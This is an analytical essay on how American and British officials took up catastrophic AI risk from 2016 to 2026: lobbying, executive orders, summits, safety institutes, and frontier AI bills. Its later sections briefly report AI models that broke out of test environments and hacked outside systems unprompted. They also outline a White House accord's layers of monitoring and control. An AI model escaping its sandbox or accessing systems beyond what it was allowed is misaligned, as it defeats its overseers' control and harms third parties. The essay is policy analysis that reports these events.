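This openness did not often lead to action. About one office in ten was very interested and considering introducing legislation or playing a major part in someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staff members who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill, or about one for every 12 to 18 meetings. Many others seemed sincerely concerned but had no plans to work on the issue and didn't expect their member of Congress to either.

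Even these modest figures may overstate how receptive Congress was. As Orpheus pointed out, staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell them that a meeting had been a waste of time. Only people willing to talk about AI answered the emails. Orpheus also rarely stressed loss of control or superintelligence, listing them among other dangers. An official could therefore have agreed with most of what Orpheus said while thinking mainly about hackers and biological weapons.

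The timing of Orpheus's meetings limits what the account can show about earlier years. Orpheus thought that AI was "very hot right now" and that the same emails on another subject would have led to far fewer meetings. Partway through the meetings, the extinction statement came out and Orpheus began to cite it. So these staff had already been through the events that, on the rival explanation, made them receptive.

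Most staff had no strong opinion about AI risk, and Orpheus wrote that Congress did not have "cached takes on AI policy", meaning ready-made positions. If they had no settled view after six months of headlines about ChatGPT, they are unlikely to have had one in 2021. This fits neither explanation neatly, because an official who has never considered a risk isn't already willing to take it seriously, but has no objection to overcome either. A visitor in 2021 might have met fewer officials opposed to the idea than people in AI safety expected, but also found it much harder to get an appointment.

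### Briefings in Britain and later in Washington

The British accounts are later still. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's work for ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Another eight meetings were with staff only.

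That is a lot of briefings for one adviser, but it covers roughly 25 of the 650 members of the Commons. The tally includes only people who agreed to meet, and it comes from someone whose job was to persuade them. By 2026 it had grown to more than 140 lawmakers, according to *Cheat Sheet*, a guide for volunteers who lobby on AI. The larger tally still leaves out anyone who declined a meeting.

The guide recommends trying out new arguments on legislators' staff because staff are candid about what works. Orpheus had concluded nearly the opposite, that staff were too polite for a visitor to tell what they thought. Both could be true, since staff might be frank about an argument and still hide what they think of the person making it.

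Volunteers from PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, had similar difficulty in 2026. They asked congressional staff to support a US-China treaty to do so, and asked for public statements on extinction risk. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes the meetings as hard to evaluate but apparently positive, with useful questions and some signs of interest.

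These later requests were much bolder than anything the White House received in 2016, so a friendly reception would be stronger evidence if it led to votes. But it would only be evidence about legislators in 2025 and 2026. By the time García Martínez began briefing British parliamentarians, their prime minister had warned about losing control of AI, and a state institute had tested for it. A member's polite attention in 2025 therefore doesn't show whether they would have listened, or even answered the email, in 2021.

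## How long did the concern last?

The American reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain also changed governments but kept its testing institute. In the spring of 2026, an AI model that was unusually good at hacking revived the subject in Washington. By December, members of Congress had proposed the strongest AI bills so far, though none had become law.

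### The end of the executive order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, accusing Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing" ideas on AI. That complaint might apply to the order's provisions on discrimination, but it hardly applies to the duty to report whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which Trump also revoked.

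Agencies had finished much of their work under the order before it was revoked. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), they had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the order's first year. Revoking the order did not undo finished studies, but it ended the reporting duty, which had no set end date. The Commerce Department never finalised the quarterly reporting system it had proposed in September 2024.

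Two of the order's measures against catastrophe soon returned in similar form. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and to attach a DNA-screening condition to federal research money, as Biden's order had done. Even so, a White House fact sheet from June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, described the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations".

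### From Bletchley to Paris

The summits moved away from catastrophe more gradually. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. The promise was voluntary, but stronger than any that companies had made at Bletchley.

France hosted the next meeting in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit and gave most of the agenda to other subjects, such as jobs and investment. Two months earlier, Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the AI think tank KIRA, had written in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the French government seemed to have made interfering with safety efforts a central priority.

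Vance told the Paris audience that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that large companies might want safety rules for their own benefit, a suspicion senators had raised with Altman in 2023.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text did too little about national security, so at least one of the two governments that refused wanted more attention to severe risks. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley continued, still led by Yoshua Bengio.

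### Two institutes under new names

The Labour Party won Britain's general election in July 2024. It could easily have closed the AI Safety Institute, which a Conservative prime minister had founded and no act of Parliament protected. In December 2024, Leicht found that Labour seemed to be mostly upholding its predecessor's commitments, and called Britain an exception among the governments he surveyed.

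On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on loss of control, although people who had heard Vance that week could easily have taken the new name as a retreat. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. It gave up work on present harms such as bias, which the critics of Bletchley had wanted more of.

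Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, so Britain stayed at the level of state capacity.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He made it the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and told it to examine foreign models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. It would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but his announcement did not list loss of control.

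CAISI kept its funding. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, put its appropriation at $15 million, compared with up to $10 million in 2024.

### Altman returns to the Senate

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI for Trump to undo. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

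Some states went ahead with their own laws. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the order Trump had revoked eight months earlier. Trahan's office also counts New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the leading state laws on frontier safety. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House called an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of state laws.

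Sam Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz, who had asked about Skynet in 2016, chaired the committee and titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Two years after asking for a licensing agency, Altman said that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

The two positions are hard to reconcile, since a licence is a form of government approval. But the senators Altman faced in 2023 wanted an agency, while the chairman he faced in 2025 opposed one. His testimony is probably better evidence of what OpenAI thought it could get from Washington each time than of how dangerous he thought AI was. Altman's position had changed again by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he and Greg Brockman had called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

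### Hacking brings the subject back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their systems. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called Mythos "a wakeup call" and said that the dangers were no longer hypothetical. The institute had warned of them for years, so its response is a poor guide to how others reacted, and the White House's behaviour is a better one.

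Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models in May, then called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters. On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409.

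The table compares *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) with Biden's 2023 order, using the Federal Register text of both.

| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers from models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| Models covered | Those above a published amount of training compute | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
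| Developers' part | Must report training, security and test results | May ask whether a model qualifies, and may share it |
| Government access to the model | None required | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, if the developer agrees |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | Nothing |
| Foreigners training models on US cloud services | Commerce must propose reporting rules | Nothing |
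| Biological and chemical threats | Studies, testing tools and DNA screening | Nothing |
| Critical infrastructure | Agencies must work towards making safety guidelines mandatory | Agencies must offer defensive tools to hospitals, banks and utilities |
| Software flaws | Pilot projects to find them in government systems with AI | A clearinghouse for finding and fixing them with industry |
| Licensing | Creates none | Creates none, and authorises none |
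| Agencies in charge of frontier models | Commerce | Treasury, the National Security Agency and Homeland Security |
| Civil rights, jobs, immigration | Much of the order | Nothing, apart from hiring cybersecurity staff |

The biggest difference is that the part of Trump's order on AI models is voluntary for developers. His order also no longer covers loss of control. Biden's order called for recommendations on further rules, while Trump's states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or approval requirement, though this doesn't prevent Congress from creating one.

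The later order is better designed in two respects. It selects models by what they can do, as Altman had preferred in 2023, and it gives government testers a way to examine the model itself. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the National Security Agency has set it sensibly. The order also wouldn't cover a model that could help design a pathogen unless that model was also good at hacking.

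The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that a 30-day review might be too short. It was also unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse, since the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its next budget. The service also noticed a shift from "safety", such as aligning AI with human values, to "security", such as protection from cyberattacks. The British government had made the same change in wording, but its institute kept studying control. The nearest equivalent in Trump's policy is a memorandum of 5 June on national security, which requires defence and intelligence agencies to make sure that any AI systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable".

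In practice the administration was stricter than its order. By July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration was already doing. Although the president officially opposed licensing, he had gone further in restricting a single model than the predecessor whose "top-down regulatory approach" his White House criticised.

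### The models break out

In July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into outside systems. Within days, on 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, gave the breakout as a reason for the bill, saying this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The same day, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on another House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

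Getting the bills to a vote was harder. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

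Hawley, Blumenthal and Kennedy had all questioned Altman in May 2023. Their interest had lasted more than three years, through a period when the White House had none.

Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had spent four years learning about AI and had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He was not sure everyone in Congress had done the same. Like the senators in 2023, he brought up the failure to regulate social media.

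Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from accessing systems in unintended ways.
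- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more of the catastrophic dangers than the June order, which dealt with people using AI to hack. The accord also covers models that hack without being asked to, as several had done that summer. But it created no legal duty. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

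Four of the six companies had made similar promises to Biden's White House in July 2023. Like those promises, the accord leaves room for legislation, referring vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The administration did follow up by giving developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

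### Three proposals in December

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
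| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman, Bengio and Russell requested in 2023. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. None of the 2023 hearings or orders produced anything similar. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get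 emergency powers almost at once.

The sponsors gave different reasons for it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs talked about models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy, from Utah, said that companies should "show they've done their homework" and that states should keep room for their own safeguards. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, a year after Trump signed his order against such laws.

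Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three proposals. Jay Obernolte of California, who had led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking. In 2024 Leicht had doubted that two years of advocacy had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. The proposals are stronger than his forecast might suggest, but he was writing about laws, and Congress still hadn't passed one.

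### Shallow, partisan or driven by events?

The concern of 2023 largely faded in the Senate as a body and in Altman's testimony once the subject became inconvenient, as we would expect if it had been shallow. But shallow concern doesn't explain why some senators were still working on the problem in 2026, why a hostile administration adopted parts of Biden's biosecurity policy within six months, or why a new British government kept an institute devoted to severe risks and then started a fund for alignment research.

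The timing of the American reversal points to party politics. The government stopped requiring companies to report test results on 20 January 2025, the day the White House changed hands, and nothing about AI made that a natural date to stop. Seven weeks earlier, Leicht had warned that Biden's order was in danger because safety advocates had "failed to insulate" it from politics. Yet Congress had passed no frontier AI law while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, though Republicans controlled the House from January 2023. Hawley and Kennedy are Republicans, as is Trump, whose administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. In Britain, a Conservative government began the work and a Labour one continued it. Partisanship explains why the reporting duty ended when it did, but it explains little about why interest returned under the president who had ended it.

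The third possibility is that official attention follows what AI can visibly do and fades between shocks. This accounts for both surges and much of what officials chose to act on. ChatGPT and voice cloning came before an order that dealt heavily with fakes. A model good at hacking came before an order about hacking, and the breakouts came before an accord on models that access systems in unintended ways. Houchin's statement makes the link explicit.

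But capability kept rising in 2024 and 2025 while interest in Washington fell. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at reasoning. The release was a shock, and most officials in Washington took it as a reason to go faster. A demonstration of capability seems to make people cautious only when they see a danger in it, and many saw a competitor. California also wrote its law during the quiet period, with no incident comparable to those of 2026. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities go well beyond what the events of that summer called for, so somebody must have supplied the idea.

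This last explanation still fits the most facts, provided that party politics decided which American measures survived the quiet period. The British institute is harder to explain, because it kept its staff and its subject without a new shock or a sympathetic party to protect it. Neither major party in Britain had campaigned against it, and it was useful to whichever was in office. Nobody had much reason to close it either, since it could not stop a company from releasing a model.

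## Would earlier outreach have been premature, or would it have prepared the ground?

An early public campaign would probably have achieved little, because advocates had no alarming product to point to before ChatGPT and no agreed rule to ask for. Training people for government work was more promising. Some organisations did this before 2023, and several of the people they supported went on to shape American policy. But experts were still drafting policy proposals when officials began to ask for them in the spring of 2023.

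### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2011, made the fullest case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he argued that people would know more about AI later and would have more to spend on the problem if they saved their resources. He thought useful work on a technology's dangers usually starts from a concrete design, and nobody had one for general AI. He allowed that if AI might take off suddenly, with no chance to intervene afterwards, people would have to start early because they could not know when it would happen. But he considered a sudden takeoff unlikely and expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

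His interviewers replied with an argument they had heard from several other people. Even if AI was far off, building a field of people who understood its risks would take a long time, and some of the problems they studied now would probably still matter later. Hanson asked them to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction, and said the time to build a field is "just before you want to use a field".

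That is a sensible rule, but its result depends on the date. Less than four years after the interview, governments began looking for people who understood AI risk, and it takes about that long to found a think tank and train its staff. By Hanson's own test, 2019 was a good time to start. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he argued for waiting again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* and complained that advocates had far more resources than sceptics.

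Hanson also worried that if many people raised the alarm before the problem was acute, the public would learn to treat such warnings as fearmongering and might ignore them when they mattered. In 2023, some people who were worried about AI similarly feared that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the politicians who had spoken up would look silly just as the real danger arrived.

There is little sign that early warnings did this kind of damage. Legislators joked about Elon Musk, the loudest early voice, in 2016 and 2018, but they kept quoting him and took up the subject readily enough in 2023. Musk was only one man, though, and a 2017 campaign that predicted disaster by 2022 would have been a fairer test of Hanson's worry. It might well have gone badly.

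Holden Karnofsky's caution had more practical effect because he had money to give away. He led Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought this made the subject urgent, but he also thought publicity could do harm in three steps:

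1. Attention leads to exaggerated stories in the press.
2. The stories lead governments to regulate too early or badly.
3. AI researchers who oppose the regulation become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

In his view, regulation in 2016 would have either slowed down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or driven research underground or abroad. He was even wary of paying people to study how AI might be misused, because they would have a reason to seek as much attention as possible.

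His own enquiries gave some grounds for optimism about researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 of them to talk, spoken to 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. But a few prominent researchers it suspected of being sceptics declined, so the sample probably made the field look friendlier than it was.

Karnofsky admitted that press attention had already created a risk of bad regulation. He concluded that somebody should fund institutions able to tell governments whether and when to regulate, even if their answer for the foreseeable future was "don't". No government regulated the most capable models in the next six years, although Musk was publicly asking for it. Karnofsky belongs on both sides of this debate, because he opposed publicity and early rules but favoured fellowships and slow, steady support for a growing field.

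### Nobody agreed what to ask for

The lack of a specific policy to ask for was a stronger reason to wait. Carrick Flynn, who worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in 2017 that "entangled and under-defined" research questions were holding up the whole field. His essay, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, is now marked as no longer endorsed. Flynn argued that until somebody resolved these questions, most people who wanted to help would have no clear policy to promote. He suggested that they take government jobs in the meantime to "tool up". He also thought the field might have only a short period in which it needed to mobilise many people at once, so it was very valuable to be ready to act at short notice.

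One reader objected that nobody could work out a strategy for governments from first principles. The reader knew the medical establishment from the inside, and thought someone with years of experience in it could refute ten clever outsiders' theories in minutes. If governments are similar, the researchers needed to talk to officials to find out what to ask for, and waiting until the research was finished would have been a mistake.

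The problem lasted for years. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, wrote in 2021 that it was hard to name a policy goal that would clearly improve the outcome. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing the question with other experienced people, who did not even agree on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

In October and November 2022, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people who knew the field what overall plan they had for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, and how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals. Of these, 107 replied. The survey was a reasonable way to look for common ground, but it came very late, as ChatGPT was released on 30 November.

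By April 2023 Muehlhauser was ready to name specific policies. "Much has changed", he wrote for Open Philanthropy, and he listed twelve that he tentatively favoured for the United States. They included licences to develop the most powerful models, compulsory testing, tracking of advanced chips, reports of accidents and near misses, and a way to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency. He warned that none had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that as far as he knew none was detailed enough to implement immediately, though experts had begun to draft some of the details.

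Some of this work could have gone ahead despite disagreement about the ultimate goal. A government that knows who is training the largest models, and what their tests have found, is better off whether it later decides to speed AI up, slow it down or leave it alone. Bill Hibbard had asked for something like this in 2016. Somebody could have drafted a reporting duty years before 2023 without first settling which path to catastrophe was most likely.

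### The argument on LessWrong

In the summer of 2023, a reader of LessWrong, an online forum that had hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, asked why people working on AI alignment had been so unprepared for the outside world's interest. They had been worried for nearly 20 years, and the reader thought they could have used that time to write accessible material for the public, train people to speak to the press, build contacts in politics and place a generation of sympathisers in government. The reader granted that this was far more obvious in hindsight.

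Several answers concerned what people had expected. In the early 2000s, many of them, like Yudkowsky, expected someone to build general AI in a basement, because it seemed to require an insight rather than a data centre. If so, there was little point in lobbying governments, which would not know whom to regulate. Regulation became more practical once large companies were doing huge training runs, but people were slow to change their thinking.

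Other answers were about a shortage of people. A former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute recalled a discussion there around 2019 about the growing hostility between people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics, meaning present harms such as bias. The researcher guessed that the quarrel would escalate once AI risk became mainstream, and proposed easy remedies, such as visits to each other's conferences. The institute did nothing because nobody had the time. It had dozens of topics like this, each of which deserved a whole organisation and got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's working week.

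Some of the reluctance to do outreach was cultural. Many people on the forum objected that a 2022 contest for one-line arguments about AI risk was too much like political advocacy. A volunteer who had been building public information websites said the community had many more thinkers than doers, and that the thinkers sometimes discouraged broad outreach.

At least one researcher, connected with the Center for AI Safety, saw the change coming. They had cut back on technical work during 2022 to concentrate on outreach, partly because well-connected people at a party had begun to sound anxious about AI. They also held back a finished paper for months to publish it after GPT-4. Another researcher, at an industrial laboratory, had expected the subject to become mainstream eventually but was surprised by how suddenly it did. This researcher had assumed that advocates could raise their demands gradually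 as more people came round. Without that assumption, they would have wanted some very large requests ready in advance.

A few people rejected the question's premise. One credited two decades of groundwork for the British government's spending on AI safety, sympathetic press coverage and the famous names on the extinction statement. Another replied that people worried about AI catastrophe had been moving to Washington since around 2015 with funders' support, though it was not obvious what their strategy was or whether they had planned for a sudden rise in interest.

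Someone who had lived in Washington for about a year and a half reported knowing 10 to 20 people there who worked on AI policy full time or mainly for its sake, and having met perhaps 100 more. This person said most had started before 2022 and had ordinary jobs in think tanks or government. They tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 percent, while estimates of 30 percent or more were common on the forum. They therefore cared more about policies that would also be useful if no catastrophe came.

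The people recalling these events have reputations at stake, and nobody checked their accounts. But the accounts fit with Orpheus's finding in spring 2023 that almost nobody in AI governance had raised catastrophic risk with congressional staff. Washington already had people who understood the issue, but it seems that nobody had the job of deciding what they should all ask for when the opportunity came.

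### From think tanks into government

People who wanted to start sooner mostly had this quiet kind of work in mind. In 2021 Muehlhauser advised readers to build credibility over many years of service so that they could help once the right policies became clearer. He guessed that the period of decisive choices would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, so even someone actively preparing expected more time than there was.

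The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose founding director was Jason Matheny, is the clearest case of this approach. Politico reported in an October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that he hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help with AI policy. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan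 became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the government introduced in early October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

This is good evidence that a think tank set up in 2019 could affect policy within four years. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since the stated purpose of the controls was to hold back China. The Washington Examiner also acknowledged that Buchanan's ties to CSET do not prove its donors were directing him, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

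The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in government offices for a year or more. Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023, according to Politico, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's office had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

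The fellows' influence is much harder to determine. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and a Senate committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor law. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it neither screens applicants for their views on AI risk nor sends fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued a range of views.

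Supporters and critics of the programme agreed that it succeeded partly because Congress had very few staff who understood the technology. An office that badly needs an expert will probably listen to the one it has, regardless of who pays the expert's salary. Representative Bill Foster had complained about this shortage in 2018.

In Britain the evidence is thinner. Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but that doesn't show how the jobs they held in 2023 came to exist. The British taskforce recruited from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, and from other groups that had worried about catastrophe for years. Without those groups the taskforce would have had far fewer people to hire. But Rishi Sunak had taken up the subject before most of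 the recruits arrived, and no public source traces his change of mind to anything advocates did before 2023.

### Who wrote the compute threshold?

Executive Order 14110's reporting requirement, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, is the best test of whether earlier work made it into federal policy. The general idea of using computing power as a measure was older than the order. Greg Brockman had used it to describe AI progress to Congress in 2018, and the chip controls of October 2022 used a performance threshold to decide which chips were sensitive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal study, notes that various scholars and AI companies supported a threshold for training.

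The detailed proposals seem to have come after ChatGPT. In March 2023, Britain's white paper suggested reports on models "over a certain size". The following month, Muehlhauser proposed controls on models trained with, for example, a billion dollars' worth of computing. If a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent, a billion dollars buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, or about seven times the threshold Biden chose.

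Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He told them that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that they should keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was not final. Matheny was by then RAND's chief executive, and Alstott had worked with him in the Biden White House.

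In September, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations. Biden signed the order six weeks later. Politico then reported that RAND had played a large part in drafting it, as summarised in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A later letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) to Matheny cites Politico's report that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duty. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

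The letter came from Ted Cruz, by then the committee's senior Republican, and is openly hostile. He described the order as a plan to control speech and pointed out that it contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. The overlap is suggestive, but the White House had been working on the order for months before Alstott testified, so the influence could have run in either direction, or both could have drawn on the same discussions. RAND told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which doesn't rule out a role for his staff.

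Even by its own account, then, RAND influenced the order. How much of the text came from RAND is disputed, and no public source shows who proposed the 10^26 figure.

| Link | Documented | Not documented |
|---|---|---|
| CSET and the White House, 2021–2022 | Matheny hired Buchanan, who helped to design the chip controls | Whether worry about catastrophe shaped the controls |
| RAND and the executive order | RAND gave recommendations for some provisions | How much of the final text was RAND's, and who chose the threshold |
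| Alstott's licensing proposal | Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff had received it | Whether it affected the Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
| Horizon and the Senate | Fellows worked for the senators who led on AI | What the senators did differently because of them |
| AI safety groups and the British taskforce | The taskforce hired some of their researchers | Whether earlier outreach helped to create it |

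The White House also listened to people outside these think tanks, such as Tristan Harris, so one network of funders does not deserve all the credit or blame.

The work before 2023 mainly supplied people. Matheny, Buchanan and Alstott had already worked in think tanks and government, and knew how the White House operated. The proposals mostly date from 2023, and Muehlhauser's warning that April suggests they were still rough. If somebody had paid in 2019 or 2020 for a few years of careful drafting, Blumenthal and Hawley might have had a full bill to introduce in September 2023 instead of an outline. It still might not have passed, given how little interest most senators showed.

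### How long does a briefing last?

Private briefings are cheap, but officials change jobs. Suppose 20 percent of briefed officials leave their posts each year. If advocates had briefed 100 officials in 2017, about 26 (100 × 0.8^6) would still have been in post in 2023. If they had waited until 2021, 64 (100 × 0.8^2) would have been.

| When advocates hold the briefings | Total briefed | Still in post in 2023 |
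|---|---|---|
| All in 2017 | 100 | 26 |
| 20 a year from 2017 to 2021 | 100 | 43 |
| All in 2021 | 100 | 64 |

If turnover is 20 percent a year, which is only an assumption, advocates would have had to brief 244 officials in 2017 to have as many remaining in 2023 as from 100 briefed in 2021. The calculation also ignores forgetting, which makes early briefings look more effective than they were, since few people remember a half-hour meeting from six years earlier.

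However, outreach to officials is not always wasted when they leave their posts. Matheny, for example, was on a government task force in 2016 and at the White House by 2021. An official who takes a concern seriously and is later promoted may be more useful than several who stay where they are. This is a reason to build a few long relationships rather than hold many single meetings.

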